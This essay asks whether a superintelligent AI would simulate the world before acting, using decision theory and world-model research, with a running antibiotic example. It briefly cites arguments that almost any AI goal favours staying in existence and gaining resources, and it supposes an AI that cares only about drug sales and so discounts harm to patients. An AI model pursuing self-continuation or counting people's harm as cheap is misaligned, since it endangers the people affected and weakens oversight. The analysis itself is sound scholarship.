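# Would a superintelligence simulate the real world before acting in it?

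## What it would mean for an AI to simulate the world

Many AI systems try out their actions in a model before they carry them out. A chess program plays through possible continuations before it moves a piece, and engineers train robots in simulated rooms where falls do no damage. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. An AI far more capable than people might do this for the world at large, building a model of physics, people and societies and testing its plans there first. People disagree about whether it would have reason to do so, how reliable its findings would be, and how safe the practice would be.

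Suppose that such an AI has designed a new antibiotic and must decide whether to release it. Chemistry determines whether the molecule kills the bacteria, and physiology determines whether it also damages the liver. But how long the drug keeps working depends on human behavior, including how doctors prescribe it, whether patients finish the course and what farmers feed their cattle. The AI could release the drug and watch what happens, but nobody can recall a resistant strain once it has spread. A simulation seems to offer a way to find out beforehand, but it is much less clear what kind of simulation the AI would need and how much of the world it would have to include.

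### Superintelligence and instrumental reasons

A *superintelligence* is an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every domain. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require it to be more capable than large organisations of people, not just the best individual. They also warn that it would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it could cure ageing or rearrange matter at will. In some tasks, superior intelligence gives no advantage. For example, no player can do better than draw against a careful opponent at noughts and crosses. Prediction may have limits too, so we can't tell from the definition of superintelligence what such a system could simulate.

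A *final goal* is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental reason* is a reason to do something because it helps with many different final goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that a few means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, serve almost any final goal, which allows some predictions about a superintelligence whose goals are unknown. He expected that "agents will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information". For example, an AI that aimed to cure infections and an AI that aimed to maximise drug sales would both gain from knowing how an antibiotic behaves. Much of the case for simulation rests on this point. But Bostrom added that knowledge takes time, effort and storage, and that it has no instrumental value if it will never affect a decision.

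Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent may have no reason to pursue something useful if getting it takes too much time or risk. A fortune would help most people with their aims, yet few try to become billionaires, because the money isn't worth the time and the risk of failure to them. A superintelligence whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its own mind first, since that would delay the milk. Gallow modelled a superintelligence with randomly drawn desires and found that rationality biases its choices towards options that leave less to chance. He found no such bias towards cognitive enhancement or acquiring resources. A large simulation would also take time and computing power, so an AI might not build one even if the results would be useful.

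### Three things that "simulating the world" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different things, and it is easy to argue for one of them and conclude another.

In the least demanding sense, an AI simulates the world if it contains a *world model*, which is whatever lets it predict what follows from an action in a given situation. A world model need not be a separate program or have a visual form. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that even a system trained only to pick actions can be viewed as implicitly containing one, and under certain assumptions it is a theorem that a sufficiently general agent must. An AI that expects resistance to rise when doctors prescribe antibiotics carelessly has a world model of antibiotic use, even if no engineer could find where that expectation is stored.

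An agent can also run its model forward to compare actions. It supposes an action, predicts the result, treats that result as the new starting point and predicts again. A *simulation*, in the basic sense, is a world model run forward step by step to produce a possible course of events. The AI with the antibiotic might project ten years of resistance under unrestricted sale and ten years under hospital-only use. A few dozen equations about infection and prescription rates might be enough, without representing individual patients.

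*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works, distinguishes simulating the world from predicting a single step and sets three conditions for simulation. The projected futures must stay usable over many steps, even though errors compound. They must also change in a stable and sensible way when the action changes, and respect the laws of the domain, whether those are the laws of mechanics or the norms of an institution. A model can meet one condition and fail another. For example, its projected futures may be coherent but the same whatever the agent does, in which case they don't help the agent choose an action.

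The phrase "simulate the world" often brings to mind a separate, detailed environment with streets, hospitals, and simulated people who fall ill, see a doctor and forget their pills. Bostrom mentions simulated lives and civilisations as something a superintelligence might use abundant computing power for, but he does not present them as a planning tool. Such an environment also raises the moral question of whether the people in it could suffer, which a set of equations does not.

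The case for the predictive model is much stronger than the case for the populated environment. An agent that picks actions for their results has to anticipate those results somehow, and it is hard to describe a superintelligence that could not. The case for running the model forward needs one more modest premise, that some consequences arrive only after several steps. The case for the populated environment needs much more. The decision would have to depend on details of individual lives that no summary captures, and a statistical forecast or a small real trial would have to be an inadequate substitute. The AI would also have to know enough about real people to make the simulated ones behave like them. These conditions might all hold for some decisions, but none of them follows from the fact that intelligent agents predict. An argument that a superintelligence would surely simulate its plans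 may therefore support only the predictive model.

### States, actions and rollouts

A delivery robot is enough to show how an agent compares actions in a model. The robot carries one parcel, and its situation, or *state*, is always one of three: on the way, delivered or stuck. While it is on the way it has two *actions* to choose from at each step, a shortcut across a courtyard and the main road. A *transition probability* is the chance of arriving in a particular next state, given the present state and the action; textbooks write it as p(next state | state, action). The robot's world model consists of these six numbers:

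| Action while on the way | Delivered | Stuck | Still on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Main road | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The *reward* is a score for how well things go relative to the goal. The robot gets 10 points for a delivery, loses 10 if it gets stuck and loses 1 for every step it travels. The trip ends when the robot makes the delivery or gets stuck. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each situation. The two simplest are "always take the shortcut" and "always take the main road".

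The robot can compare policies using *rollouts*. A rollout is one run of the model in which each prediction becomes the input of the next, and its length in steps is its *horizon*. One rollout of the main-road policy might go "still on the way, still on the way, delivered", for a score of 10 − 3 = 7. Another might end in delivery at the first step, for a score of 9. The robot could average over thousands of rollouts, but this case is small enough to calculate the averages directly. The shortcut scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 5 at every horizon, because the trip is over after one step either way. The main road scores only 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 at a horizon of one. At a horizon of two, there is an even chance that the robot needs a second attempt, which also scores 4 on average, so the total is 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. A third step raises it to 7. With the same model, the robot therefore takes the shortcut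 if it looks one step ahead and the main road if it looks two or three steps ahead.

Unlike the robot, which knows which state it is in, the AI with the antibiotic does not know how common resistant bacteria already are. It must infer the state from *observations*, in this case laboratory reports from some hospitals. In the standard treatment, which Zhu sets out, the agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities with its transition model whenever it acts, and revises them by Bayes' rule when the next observation arrives. Its rollouts then start from an estimate of the present state, which may be wrong even where the transition model is right.

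### Which details a model needs

AI researchers apply the term "world model" to tools that do different jobs. World Labs sorts them by their output. A *renderer* produces observations, mostly images for people to look at. A *simulator* produces states, with geometry and dynamics that people and programs can compute on, and a *planner* produces actions. A renderer can generate a flawless drone shot of a city whose buildings fall apart when someone tries to drive through its streets. In the antibiotic case, it could show a convincing ward of recovering patients without containing any usable estimate of how many would recover.

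*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, makes a related distinction between predictive world models, which forecast future states given an action, and generative world simulators, which produce realistic sensory data and may not allow any interactive control. Confusing the two distorts how researchers measure progress. They may mistake a video generator for a world model because it scores well on image quality, and dismiss a small model that plans well as too narrow to be one.

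In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory objects that World Labs' scheme classifies outputs without specifying what kind of model produces them. A single internal model could produce pictures, states or proposed actions, depending on the query. World Labs accepts much of this. It says a system that understands how a cup sits on a table should be able to draw the cup, predict the effect of a push and plan a grasp, and it expects the three categories to merge. A superintelligence would presumably have a merged model. It could then answer the same question with a quick forecast or a detailed rendering, and being able to produce the rendering would not be a reason to do so.

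*Fidelity* is how closely a simulation matches the real system in the respects that matter for a decision. How realistic a simulation looks is a poor guide to its fidelity. Chen and Zhu (2026) argue in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* that models which predict pixels very well still frequently violate physical constraints and fail when someone intervenes in the scene. They use medicine as their test case because doctors cannot proceed by trial and error and their mistakes are irreversible. In the delivery robot example, the model can have the wrong colour for the courtyard wall without affecting the robot's choice, but the robot may choose badly if the model has the wrong chance of getting stuck. If the true chance were below one in ten, the shortcut would beat the main road even at a horizon of three.

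A useful model can leave out most of the world. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) considers designers who want to test a simple robot in a simulated environment. They could in principle simulate the quantum dynamics of the whole planet, but that would include places the robot cannot reach and detail too fine to make a difference to it. On the paper's account, an ideal model depends only on the actions open to the agent, the outcomes that can affect it and the statistical relation between the two. In this example people run the simulation to test an AI, but an AI testing its own plans can leave out irrelevant detail in the same way. GraphCast, a weather model that the Shanghai team discusses, forecasts the global atmosphere by repeatedly stepping hundreds of variables forward, without representing individual air molecules.

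How much an AI can leave out of a simulation depends on what it needs to know. Whether a drug damages the liver may depend on how one molecule fits one enzyme, which a model of average drug behaviour would miss. Predicting the spread of drug resistance may require no chemistry beyond a few measured rates, but it does require modelling prescribing habits, and people may change those habits when they hear the forecast. Partly for that reason, the Shanghai team recommends limiting social world models to bounded settings, such as small organisations with clear rules, and advises against extending them to whole nations.

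### From observation to correction

A simulation is one stage in a longer cycle. The agent observes the world, fits a model to its observations, tries plans in the model and acts. It then compares the outcome with its prediction, corrects the model and starts again. Control engineers have methods for much of this, and Zhu describes two. In *system identification*, engineers use records of a system's past behaviour to estimate the rules by which it changes. In *model predictive control*, a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again from the resulting state. Frequent replanning limits the damage from a faulty forecast, because the controller rarely has to rely on predictions about distant steps.

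If the robot's model predicts that it will get stuck about ten times in 50 trips through the shortcut, and it gets stuck only twice, it can make a small correction by lowering one number. Chu and colleagues have a separate category for systems that revise the model itself when its predictions keep failing and replanning does not help. Such a system has to trace the failure to a cause, store the repair permanently and check that the new version has not become worse at something else. They compare this kind of revision to the step from Newtonian to relativistic mechanics. An AI would need such a repair if its model of the antibiotic left out the way bacteria pass resistance genes to one another, because adjusting the existing rates would not add that mechanism.

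The cycle can also stall. Suppose the courtyard traps the robot on only 2 trips in 50, but the robot's model starts with a probability of 0.2. The robot compares the two policies at a horizon of three, chooses the main road and never enters the courtyard, so it never gets the evidence that would correct its model. More rollouts would not help, because they would all use the same wrong figure. A real trip through the courtyard would help, which is why the Shanghai team distinguishes the *epistemic* value of an action, the value of what it reveals, from its value in achieving the goal.

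The robot can make that trip easily, but Zhu points out that real trials often consume time and resources, can damage things, and in many cases can't be repeated from the same starting conditions. These are good reasons to rehearse in a simulation, but they also make the simulation's errors harder to find. An AI that released its antibiotic worldwide would get only one outcome to compare with its prediction, and only after the resistant strains had spread. If it began with a few hospitals, it would learn more slowly and learn less about the world at large, but it could still correct its model before deciding whether to release the drug worldwide.

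## When a simulated trial is worth its cost

The AI with the antibiotic could test its plan in a simulation, test it in a few hospitals, or release the drug immediately. In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers and economists worked out how to compare such options, mostly for companies deciding whether to pay for research and governments deciding whether to build on wild land.

### The value of information

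The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do if it can learn something before it chooses. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, showed how to calculate it in a 1966 paper, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. For a test of a plan, the calculation is:

value of the test = expected utility of the best choice after the test − expected utility of the best choice now − cost of the test

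*Utility* is a score for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards, and *expected utility* is the average score over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent doesn't know the test result in advance, so for the first term it works out its best choice for each possible result and averages over the results.

Suppose that a plan gains 100 if it works and loses 1,000 if it fails, and that the AI gives it a 0.7 probability of working. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −230, so without a test the AI does better to abstain and get 0. Now suppose it has a simulation that passes 90% of the plans that would work and wrongly passes 5% of those that would fail. These are the chances of the four possible cases:

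| | Simulation passes the plan | Simulation rejects the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plan would work | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Plan would fail | 0.015 | 0.285 |

If the AI acts only when a plan passes the simulation, it gains 100 with probability 0.63 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.015. The expected value is 63 − 15 = 48, so it should run the simulation if that costs less than 48. If the simulation misses a share *m* of the bad plans, the expected value is 63 − 300*m*, which reaches zero when *m* is 21%. Above that, acting on a plan that passes loses value on average, so the AI would abstain whatever the result.

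Each extra percentage point of bad plans that the simulation passes loses 3 units of value, while each extra point of good plans that it rejects loses only 0.7. The AI should therefore prefer a strict simulation to a lenient one. The simulation may also pass more bad plans than its miss rate suggests, because a search through many candidate plans tends to pick out those that the simulation overrates. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found that, in the board game Diplomacy, the gain a language model predicted for its chosen move grew with the number of candidates, while the real gain did not.

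A perfect test would let the AI carry out every good plan and no bad ones, which is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70. Howard called such a test a clairvoyant and used its value as an upper limit, since no real test can be worth more. He applied it to a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. With plausible ranges for both, knowing the rivals' lowest bid was worth 27 times as much as knowing its own costs, although the range of uncertainty was only twice as wide. Knowing that bid let the company control whether it won the contract, whereas knowing its costs only helped it avoid unprofitable work. Similarly, the quantity an AI is least sure about may not be the most valuable one to simulate.

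Even an accurate test is worth nothing if its result wouldn't change the AI's decision. Suppose that the AI already gives the plan a 0.99 probability of working. Acting at once is then worth 99 − 10 = 89. If the same simulation rejects the plan, the probability that it would work falls only to about 0.91, because most rejections are false alarms. Acting is still worth slightly more than abstaining, so the AI would go ahead either way. If it instead abstained whenever the simulation rejected the plan, its expected value would be 88.6, slightly less than if it had never run the simulation.

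### Why free evidence should not hurt

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before it decides. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, restates the proof and reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had a version of it in the 1920s. An agent that decides now must pick one act to cover every possible test result. If it waits for the result, it can pick a different act for each one. It can also pick the same act every time, so it has lost nothing. In symbols,

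Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

where g(k, j) is what act j contributes to expected utility in the cases where the result is k. In the first example, acting contributes 48 in the cases where the simulation passes the plan and −278 in the cases where it rejects it, and abstaining contributes 0 in both. Choosing after the result gives 48 + 0 = 48. Choosing before it gives the better of −230 and 0.

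The proof assumes, among other things, that the test does not change the situation. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and tests it by lighting it. Real trials often break this assumption in less obvious ways. A hospital trial reveals the drug to competitors and exposes bacteria to it for the first time. A simulation does neither, and an AI whose plan depends on surprise would have a further reason to use a simulation.

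The agent must also be sure that it will interpret the result correctly and act on it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* with nine models, the newest from 2025. In games and robot tasks, each model could try actions in an exact copy of its environment before acting. Some models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and most did worse on average with the option than without it, except for the GPT-5 family. The models had trouble deciding when to simulate and how to use the results. More recent models may be better at this, but the study shows that even an accurate simulation that takes almost no resources to run can worsen an agent's performance if the agent uses it badly.

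Philosophers have found exceptions to the theorem that an agent never has reason to refuse free evidence, even for agents that reason well by their own rules. An *evidential decision theorist* judges an act by what it is evidence for, even if the act doesn't cause it. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. The evidential theorist takes only the closed box, because taking both would be evidence that it is empty. Skyrms points out that such a player would refuse a free look inside, because after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that the theorem also fails to carry over to agents whose beliefs are too vague to fit a single probability.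 An AI's beliefs about how farmers will use a new drug might well be that vague.

### The value of computation

A hospital trial produces new facts, but a simulation only works out the consequences of facts and assumptions that the AI already has. An ideal reasoner would already know those consequences and gain nothing by calculating them. Real agents do gain, and Good used the term *dynamic probability* for probabilities that change through thinking alone. Skyrms shows that the theorem extends to this case if the agent regards the expected change in its beliefs as a genuine learning experience. In particular, its present probability must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to hold afterwards. If an AI expects its simulation to make the plan look better whatever the facts are, it fails this condition and should not treat the output as evidence.

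The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into a rule for programs in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. A program should treat each computation as an action that uses time and resources. The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the program's eventual choice minus the loss from using that time and those resources. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of one chapter, lists two cases in which computing is pointless: the loss from the time used exceeds the gain, or the result cannot make a difference.

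James Matheson had put figures on such a choice in 1968, in another paper in the Howard and Matheson collection. The bidding company could expect a profit of $281,250 if it bid at once. Building a prototype would reveal its exact costs and raise the expected profit to $291,667, but the prototype cost $20,000. The company could also run a *Monte Carlo* simulation, which draws random samples of the possible costs, for $400 plus $350 per sample. The best choice was to draw three samples and stop, because a fourth would have cost more than it added. This left an expected profit of $282,070 after expenses.

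In this case, simulation beat the real test, but it beat acting at once by only $820. Matheson also assumed that the samples came from the right distribution. With more samples, the company approached the result of a complete analysis, which was still worth less than the information from the prototype.

A simulation may add little when the agent writes it from its own knowledge. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) tested three language models on 1,590 decisions in a text-based household, where they had to find and move objects. Before each decision, the model read a note about each of four possible actions and then scored them. When the notes gave the true outcomes, the models chose correctly 8 to 11 percentage points more often. When the notes gave the model's own predictions, accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. The smallest model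 predicted success for 86% of the actions that failed. The two larger models did recognise failures, but mostly for actions they already ranked last, so these predictions could not change the choice.

Over whole tasks, though, self-simulation raised one model's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as much as true outcomes did. Notes that only reminded the model of what it had seen earlier produced two thirds of that gain. This fits the idea that computation can help an agent use what it knows, even when its predictions are poor. Computation does not supply missing facts, but the smallest model chose better, by 5 points, when it read simulations that a larger model had written, presumably because these contained knowledge it lacked. The distinction between using knowledge and acquiring it carries over to a superintelligence, but the numbers don't, because Chen and Chen tested models far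 weaker than the best of 2026 and looked only one step ahead.

### Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting

A test has an extra advantage before an irreversible decision, such as releasing the antibiotic worldwide. Suppose that releasing the drug now instead of in a year brings a benefit of 20 in the first year. After that, the drug brings a benefit of 200 if resistance stays rare, which has a probability of 0.8, and a loss of 500 if resistance spreads. Immediate release has an expected value of 20 + 160 − 100 = 80, and release after a year without research has an expected value of 60, so an analyst who compares only these two would release the drug at once. But if a year of research would reveal whether resistance will spread, the AI could wait and release the drug only if resistance won't spread. Waiting would then have an expected value of 0.8 × 200 = 160.

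The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced this reasoning in 1974 for land that a developer can build on only once. They called the extra value of waiting, here 160 − 60 = 100, *quasi-option value*. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. It proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they have no aversion to risk.

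If the first year's benefit were above 100, the AI should still release the drug immediately despite the risk. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defend the original result by arguing that irreversibility reduces the net benefit of acting, and that the decision maker then weighs benefits against costs as usual. The rule is clearest for all-or-nothing choices. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions change when a decision maker can commit by degrees.

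Waiting has this value only if the AI learns something in the meantime. As OECD's *Quasi-option value* puts it, if nothing can resolve the ignorance, "then nothing is to be gained by delay". Running a simulation with the wrong resistance rates for a year would delay action without teaching the AI anything. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish facts that research can uncover in advance from facts that can be learned only by acting. For example, an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field holds enough oil. The need to learn by acting strengthens the case for some action, but a few wells may be enough. If nobody can predict how farmers will use the antibiotic until some of them have it, a limited release may teach the AI more than any amount of simulation.

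### When other options are better

A small real trial can beat a simulation even when the full plan is irreversible. If the AI can try the first plan, which gains 100 or loses 1,000, at one hundredth of the scale, the trial gains 1 or loses 10, an expected loss of 2.3. If the trial reliably shows whether the full plan works, the AI's expected gain is 70 − 2.3 = 67.7, compared with 48 from the simulation. But if the trial took so long that the full plan's gain shrank to 50, the total would be 32.7 and the simulation would be better. The simulation would also be better if the plan allowed only one attempt, because the AI couldn't try a small version first.

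Engineers already put more work into preventing mistakes when they can't fix them later. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, contrasts software with space probes. Programmers constantly try changes and fix what breaks, because a failed attempt does little harm. Nobody can repair a probe on its way to another planet, so its builders put far more effort into getting it right before launch. A superintelligence would presumably also put more effort into testing actions it couldn't reverse, and it could leave many everyday choices untested.

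According to the website, a planner can also avoid testing altogether by building something that works whichever hypothesis is true. Its example is the GPS satellites, which it says carried one clock corrected for relativity and one without the correction. The operators could use either clock, so they didn't need to settle the physics before launch. If a plan does well under every hypothesis, testing the hypotheses wouldn't change the plan. Such plans may take more resources to carry out, and they only cover the hypotheses that the planner has thought of.

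A simulation can also lose value while it runs. If a competitor were about to enter the market and the delay cut the first plan's gain from 100 to 40, the value of the test would fall from 48 to about 10. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states that firms should commit to an irreversible project only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. The effects of delay can be irreversible too. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, waiting for better science avoids spending that may prove unnecessary but allows more warming in the meantime. The AI faces the same tradeoff if patients are dying of infections that its drug would cure.

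### Is simulation useful for almost any goal?

Good's theorem supports Bostrom's point about information because its proof puts no restriction on what utility measures, so it covers any agent that chooses by expected utility, whatever its final goal. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that self-improving systems would tend to become such agents whatever their goals were. If he was right, almost any superintelligence would have an instrumental reason to run a simulation that might change its choice, if running it took no time or resources.

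But simulations take time and other resources, and the theorem doesn't show how much a simulation is worth. In the first example, the same simulation was worth 48 when it missed 5% of bad plans and nothing when it missed 21%. Gallow's milk-fetching AI would lose more by waiting for a forecast than it could gain from having one. So an agent has reason to simulate a plan when its model is accurate enough, the result could change its decision, and the simulation takes little enough time and other resources. The theorem doesn't guarantee that these conditions hold for most plans.

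The value of a simulation also depends on the agent's goal, because utility measures only what the agent cares about. Suppose the plan's loss of 1,000 is mostly harm to patients, and the company selling the drug would bear only 10 of it. To an AI that cares about sales, acting at once is worth 70 − 3 = 67, and a perfect simulation could add only 3. The imperfect one would add nothing, because the AI would go ahead even after a rejection. An AI that cared about the patients would value the same imperfect simulation at 48.

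A defender of the convergence argument can reply that superintelligence would make simulation more worthwhile. The computing required would be smaller relative to what the AI could achieve, its models would presumably be better than anyone else's, and its plans would have larger effects. But an AI that understood the world better would also often be confident in a plan before testing it, as in the case where the plan had a 0.99 probability of working, so it would have less to learn from a simulation.

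The size of the possible loss can determine whether simulating is worthwhile. If the plan has a 0.99 probability of working but failure would mean a loss of 10,000, acting at once is worth −1, and the value of the simulation that misses 5% of bad plans rises from 0 to 84. The argument for simulation is therefore strongest for large, irreversible plans with some remaining chance of failure, where it applies to any goal that counts the loss. Even then, it depends on the AI having a good estimate of how many bad plans its simulation misses. The simulation can't supply that estimate, because a bad plan that passes looks just like a good one until somebody carries it out.

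## Why a capable agent must contain a model of its world

An AI can rehearse a plan only if it has a world model to rehearse it in. Since 1970, researchers have tried to prove that any agent that is good enough at enough things must contain such a model, even if its designers tried to train it to pick good actions without learning to predict their effects. The recent proofs are much stronger than the first one, but they concern simple, well-behaved worlds, so applying them to a superintelligence requires some care.

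### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied *regulators*, which respond to a system to keep the outcome steady. Their examples include an airport control tower and the part of a cow's brain that controls its temperature. They counted a regulator as successful if the outcomes had the lowest possible *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable they are. They proved that the simplest successful regulator always gives the same response to the same state of the system.

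Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two different ways. If the two responses lead to different outcomes, shifting some probability from the less common outcome to the more common one makes the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator wasn't the best possible. If they lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one of them and become simpler. The simplest of the best regulators therefore follows a rule that assigns one response to each state, and Conant and Ashby called such a rule a model of the system. They concluded that a brain must form models of its environment to keep its owner alive efficiently.

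The theorem is weak because it sets a low bar for what counts as a model. For example, if a vault stays at the same temperature while its door is shut, "keep the door shut" is a perfect regulator. It therefore counts as a model of the weather outside, although nobody could use it to predict the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *General agents contain world models*. They point out that a rule that assigns the same action to every state satisfies the theorem, and they don't accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

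Other researchers have reworked the theorem. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that an observer can, but need not, interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, measures how much simpler a regulator makes the system's output. The greater the simplification, the stronger the evidence that the regulator and the world share information. But to simulate a plan, an agent needs more specific information, namely the probability that a given action leads to a given result.

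### Brooks's objection

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in a 1991 paper, "Intelligence without representation", that the world is its own best model. A robot can locate a wall by looking at it, and the wall, unlike an internal model, is never out of date. Brooks held that all intelligent behaviour could emerge from loops of perception and action, without internal descriptions of the world. Richens and colleagues concede that later work has largely supported him. Engineers have built *model-free* agents, which learn to handle a wide range of tasks without learning a separate predictor.

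A model-free agent may still contain an implicit model, however, and Richens and colleagues set out to prove that a sufficiently general agent must.

### The assumptions behind the new theorem

The theorem applies to a world with finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent always sees the true state, and its policy is deterministic, so it always acts the same way given the same history and goal.

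The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, whether now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and its *depth*, written n, is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot succeeds if it either repairs a faulty machine step by step or finds an engineer and reports the fault.

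The theorem covers imperfect agents. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is the agent's *failure rate*. For example, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time. The theorem makes no assumptions about the agent's design or training.

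Under these assumptions, the agent's policy determines an estimate of every transition probability in its world, with a known limit on each estimate's error. An observer could therefore write out a world model just by giving the agent different goals and noting which action it takes first.

### Reading a probability off a bet

The delivery robot illustrates the method. Its true chance of getting stuck in the courtyard is 0.2. Suppose a technician frees the robot whenever it gets stuck, and it gets a new parcel after every delivery, so it can keep trying the shortcut. An observer wants to find out whether the robot's policy contains the figure 0.2.

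The observer gives it a goal with two alternatives. The robot can flash its lights and then get stuck at most k times in ten trips through the courtyard, or it can sound its horn and then get stuck more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of the two. After that it can't improve its odds, because chance decides whether it gets stuck on each trip. To do as well as possible, it must pick the likelier alternative at the start. The observer asks again with different values of k:

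| k | Chance of getting stuck at most k times | Chance of getting stuck more than k times | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 | Horn |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Horn |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | Lights |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | Lights |

The robot switches from horn to lights at k = 2, so the observer estimates the probability as 2/10, or 0.2. More trips would allow a finer estimate. An imperfect robot may get close bets wrong and so switch at the wrong k. With δ = 0.5, it may switch at k = 1, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62, and the observer would then estimate 0.1. But it can't switch later than k = 2, because 0.32 is less than half of 0.68.

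A robot with a false model would fail these bets. The robot in the earlier example never enters the courtyard and still believes its chance of getting stuck there is 0.2, when the true chance is 0.04. At k = 1 it would sound its horn and bet on getting stuck at least twice. That bet would succeed about 6% of the time, and the other bet 94% of the time. The robot's failure rate would be about 0.94, so it would not count as competent at this goal.

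The bets also show where Brooks's advice stops working. The robot must commit before its first trip, when it can't yet tell from looking at the courtyard how often it will get stuck. If it could make a few practice trips first, it could learn this from them. The world can therefore serve as its own model where mistakes do little harm, but an agent that has to succeed at the first attempt needs the information beforehand. Richens and colleagues give the risk of death as a possible reason why an agent might have to solve such tasks without practice. An AI is in the same position when its plan is irreversible, which is also when simulation is most valuable.

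### How accurate the model must be

For a transition with true probability P, the theorem limits the error of the estimate as follows:

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and at most about 0.0075 for one that can handle goals of depth 10,001. To lower this bound tenfold, the agent must handle goals about a hundred times as deep. A depth of 101 allows 50 attempts at the transition, since each attempt uses two sub-goals and the opening commitment uses one.

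An agent can fail often and still need a good model. At depth 10,001, an agent with δ = 0.9 might have only a tenth of the best achievable chance of success, but its policy must still encode the probability to within about 0.022. Superintelligence is defined by comparison with people, whereas δ compares an agent with the best possible one, so an AI could manage an economy better than any government and still fall far short of what is achievable. The theorem would still apply to that AI if its shortfall stayed within a fixed limit even for very long goals.

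The model's estimates can be poor for rare events. If P = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, the error at depth 101 can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. Even at depth 10,001, it can be almost half the probability. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent may not have to learn some unlikely transitions. An AI could therefore be competent at a wide range of long tasks and have no useful estimate of a one-in-a-thousand disaster. In the earlier calculations, a small chance of a very large loss was one of the best reasons to run a simulation, so the model may be least reliable in the cases where simulation would be most useful.

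The guarantee does not hold for an agent that cares only about the next step. Such an agent must know which action gives the best chance of reaching its target immediately, but it needn't know what that chance is. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. In a world where every action has the same effect, every choice is optimal, so the agent's choices are consistent with any probabilities. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, links this to the flaw in the good regulator theorem, noting that a constant rule can be enough for immediate control but fails when the agent has to coordinate several steps.

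### Testing the theorem on small agents

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then extracted a model from each agent by offering it bets. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the average error of the extracted model fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the goal depth, in line with the theorem. In this world, good average performance was enough for the method to work, even though every agent failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption that the failure rate has a limit below 1 for all goals.

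Deeper bets helped much more when the agent had more experience. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 600. For agents with 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because their own beliefs about the world were poor.

These agents were built to choose their actions using an explicit model. The extraction method had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour, but not that agents without an explicit model develop an implicit one.

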